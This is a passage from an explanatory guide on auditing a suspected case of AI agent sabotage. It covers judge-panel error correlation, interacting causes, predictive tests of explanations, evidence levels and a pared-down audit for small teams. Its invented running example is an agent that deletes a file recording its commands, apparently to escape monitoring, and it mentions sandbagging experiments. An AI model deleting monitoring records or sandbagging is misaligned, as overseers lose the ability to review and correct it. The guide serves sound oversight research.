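*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes on 1,133 pairs of answers from a standard test. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A common formula for the effective number of independent judges is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation. It gives about 3.5 independent judges for these ten. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

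*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges beyond five barely helped, and no method of weighting the votes could recover the missing information. The researchers had predicted that models from the same family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors, but neither factor explained the shared errors well, so choosing more varied judges may not help much.

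Even the effective number can make a unanimous panel look too reliable. Suppose that in 4% of innocent cases, something in the transcript, such as a file name that sounds like part of a thriller, leads every model to make a false accusation. The likelihood ratio for a unanimous accusation then can't exceed 100/4 = 25, however many models agree. The team should test the whole panel on known cases and use the panel's error rates, as it did with its five human judges. Readers should be wary of any report that gives the number of judges who agreed but not how often they all make the same mistake.

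### When two causes are both true

Protecting the file by name reduced deletions from 29% to 12%, which suggests the agent's instructions also affected the deletions. To test this, the tester runs one more version, in which the file records temperatures *and* the instructions protect it.

| | File records commands | File records temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 29% | 5% |
| Instructions protect the file | 12% | 1% |

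The vague instructions alone add 4 percentage points to the 1% in the last cell, and recording commands alone adds 11. Together they add 28, which is 13 more than the sum of their separate effects. The agent seems more willing to delete the monitoring file when its instructions give it an excuse.

Separate lists can handle this, because the panel judging the literal reading can pick it without contradicting the panel that picked sabotage. But judges need to be asked "which of these contributed?" instead of "what was the cause?", and they need to be able to choose more than one answer. The probabilities for the two causes can then add up to more than 100%. The error rates also need to come from known cases that include models with two planted causes, because a panel that is good at finding a single cause may overlook the weaker of two.

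Auditors also have to state in the report how large a contribution they are claiming. In the dispute over Aditya and Gerson's sandbagging experiments, the two sides clarified this only after several long replies. In the invented audit, the team can report that the file's monitoring role raised deletions from 5% to 29% under the original instructions and from 1% to 12% when the instructions protected the file.

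### When no explanation is known to be false

Sometimes the records are too poor to rule anything out. If the server had kept no record of disk space, error messages or the files the agent read, all five fillers would be possible causes. A judge could then pick any of them without anyone noticing that the choice was a guess, and the error rates from lists with real fillers would no longer apply.

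The team can still test how well each explanation predicts the agent's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues propose judging explanations this way because the true cause is usually unknown. The team writes ten new versions of the task and gives each explanation to a different group of readers, who haven't seen any results. The readers predict how often the agent will delete the file in each version. A control group makes the same predictions without an explanation.

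Suppose people's predictions of the agent's behavior are off by an average of 15 percentage points without an explanation, 7 with the sabotage explanation, and 18 with the literal reading. The sabotage explanation improved their predictions, and the literal reading made them slightly worse. The method doesn't give a probability that either explanation is true. An explanation can also improve predictions by naming something that only accompanies the cause, so the new versions should separate the two wherever possible.

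### What the report must contain

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a stated setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. Researchers who lack evidence at the level of their claim should weaken the claim to match the evidence they have.

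| Claim in the invented audit | Level | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the file in 29% of 200 replays | Behavioural | Yes |
| In ordinary use, the agent's deletions leave staff unable to review its work | Functional | Not yet, because the team tested only one task |
| The agent deletes the file more often because it records commands | Causal | Yes, if the two versions of the file differ in nothing else |
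| The agent wanted to escape monitoring | Causal | Probably, at 75% |

Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can already justify closer monitoring and further investigation, so a company needn't wait for causal evidence to take those steps while a dangerous model is running. They object only to describing an uncertain result as settled. In their checklist, they also ask researchers to say which of the explanations they listed beforehand remain plausible, where the effect disappears, and what the evidence doesn't establish.

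Lin and Liu propose a more specific rule for interpretability papers, which also suits audits. Researchers should state in the summary whether the finding is causal and, if so, name the method that supports that claim. They should then list the assumptions behind it in a numbered section. For each assumption, they should provide a test, a calculation of how the conclusion would change without it, or a description of what would count against it. They should also discuss what remains of the finding if the main assumptions fail.

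| Assumption | Check | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replays behave like the original session | Compare their logs, and list every simulated service | The rates describe only the simulation |
| The temperature file differs only in what it records | Repeat with a second harmless file | The agent may have responded to something else about the file |
| The panel errs as often here as on known cases | No direct test | With 14% false picks, the probability is 52% |
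| Sabotage had a 20% probability at the start | Written grounds, set by a colleague | From 5%, the probability is 39% |

In Lin and Liu's larger check of 30 interpretability papers, two readers again found no section of this kind, but they read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue.

Any evidence the team adds from inside the model has to be equally precise. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. For instance, removing activity that a probe associates with monitoring might reduce deletions, but the component could be recognising the file rather than planning to escape.

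Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take drastic action. The report should therefore lead with the replays, which anyone can understand, and use the probe as support. Redwood Research also warns that a long enough search for damning inputs might make any model look misaligned, which is another reason to state how many versions the team tried.

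A report can contain all of this and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They suggest tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Then, if someone finds a fault in the temperature file, readers can see which conclusions to discard.

### A reduced version for a small team

Two people with a day to spare can keep the parts that cost least:

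1. Save the transcript and files, and write down the grounds for suspicion with a starting probability.
2. Ask one outsider for explanations before mentioning the suspicion.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts, then replay the task in its original form and with one detail changed, perhaps 50 times each.
4. Make a list with three fillers and "none of these", and have a script shuffle it.
5. Give the list and the replays to a colleague from another project, and report the answer whatever it is.
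6. State the level of each claim and the assumptions behind it.

The largest loss is that, without known cases, the team can't measure the judge's error rates. It therefore can't calculate a likelihood ratio or honestly report that sabotage is 75% likely. It could pessimistically assume that the judge picks a false suspicion 20% of the time, as often as someone choosing at random from the five answers would. If the judge also picks a true suspicion 60% of the time, a figure borrowed from the larger team, the likelihood ratio is 3 and a 20% suspicion rises only to 43%. The report should label the 43% as an illustration.

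With one judge, the team also can't tell a careful answer from a lucky one, and without mock judges it may not notice that the wording reveals the suspicion. Fifty replays per version will detect a drop from 29% to 5% but could easily miss one from 29% to 20%. A team this small can reasonably decide to restrict the agent's permissions and investigate further. Before it tells anyone outside the company that the agent is a saboteur, it should ask a larger team to repeat the audit from the saved files.
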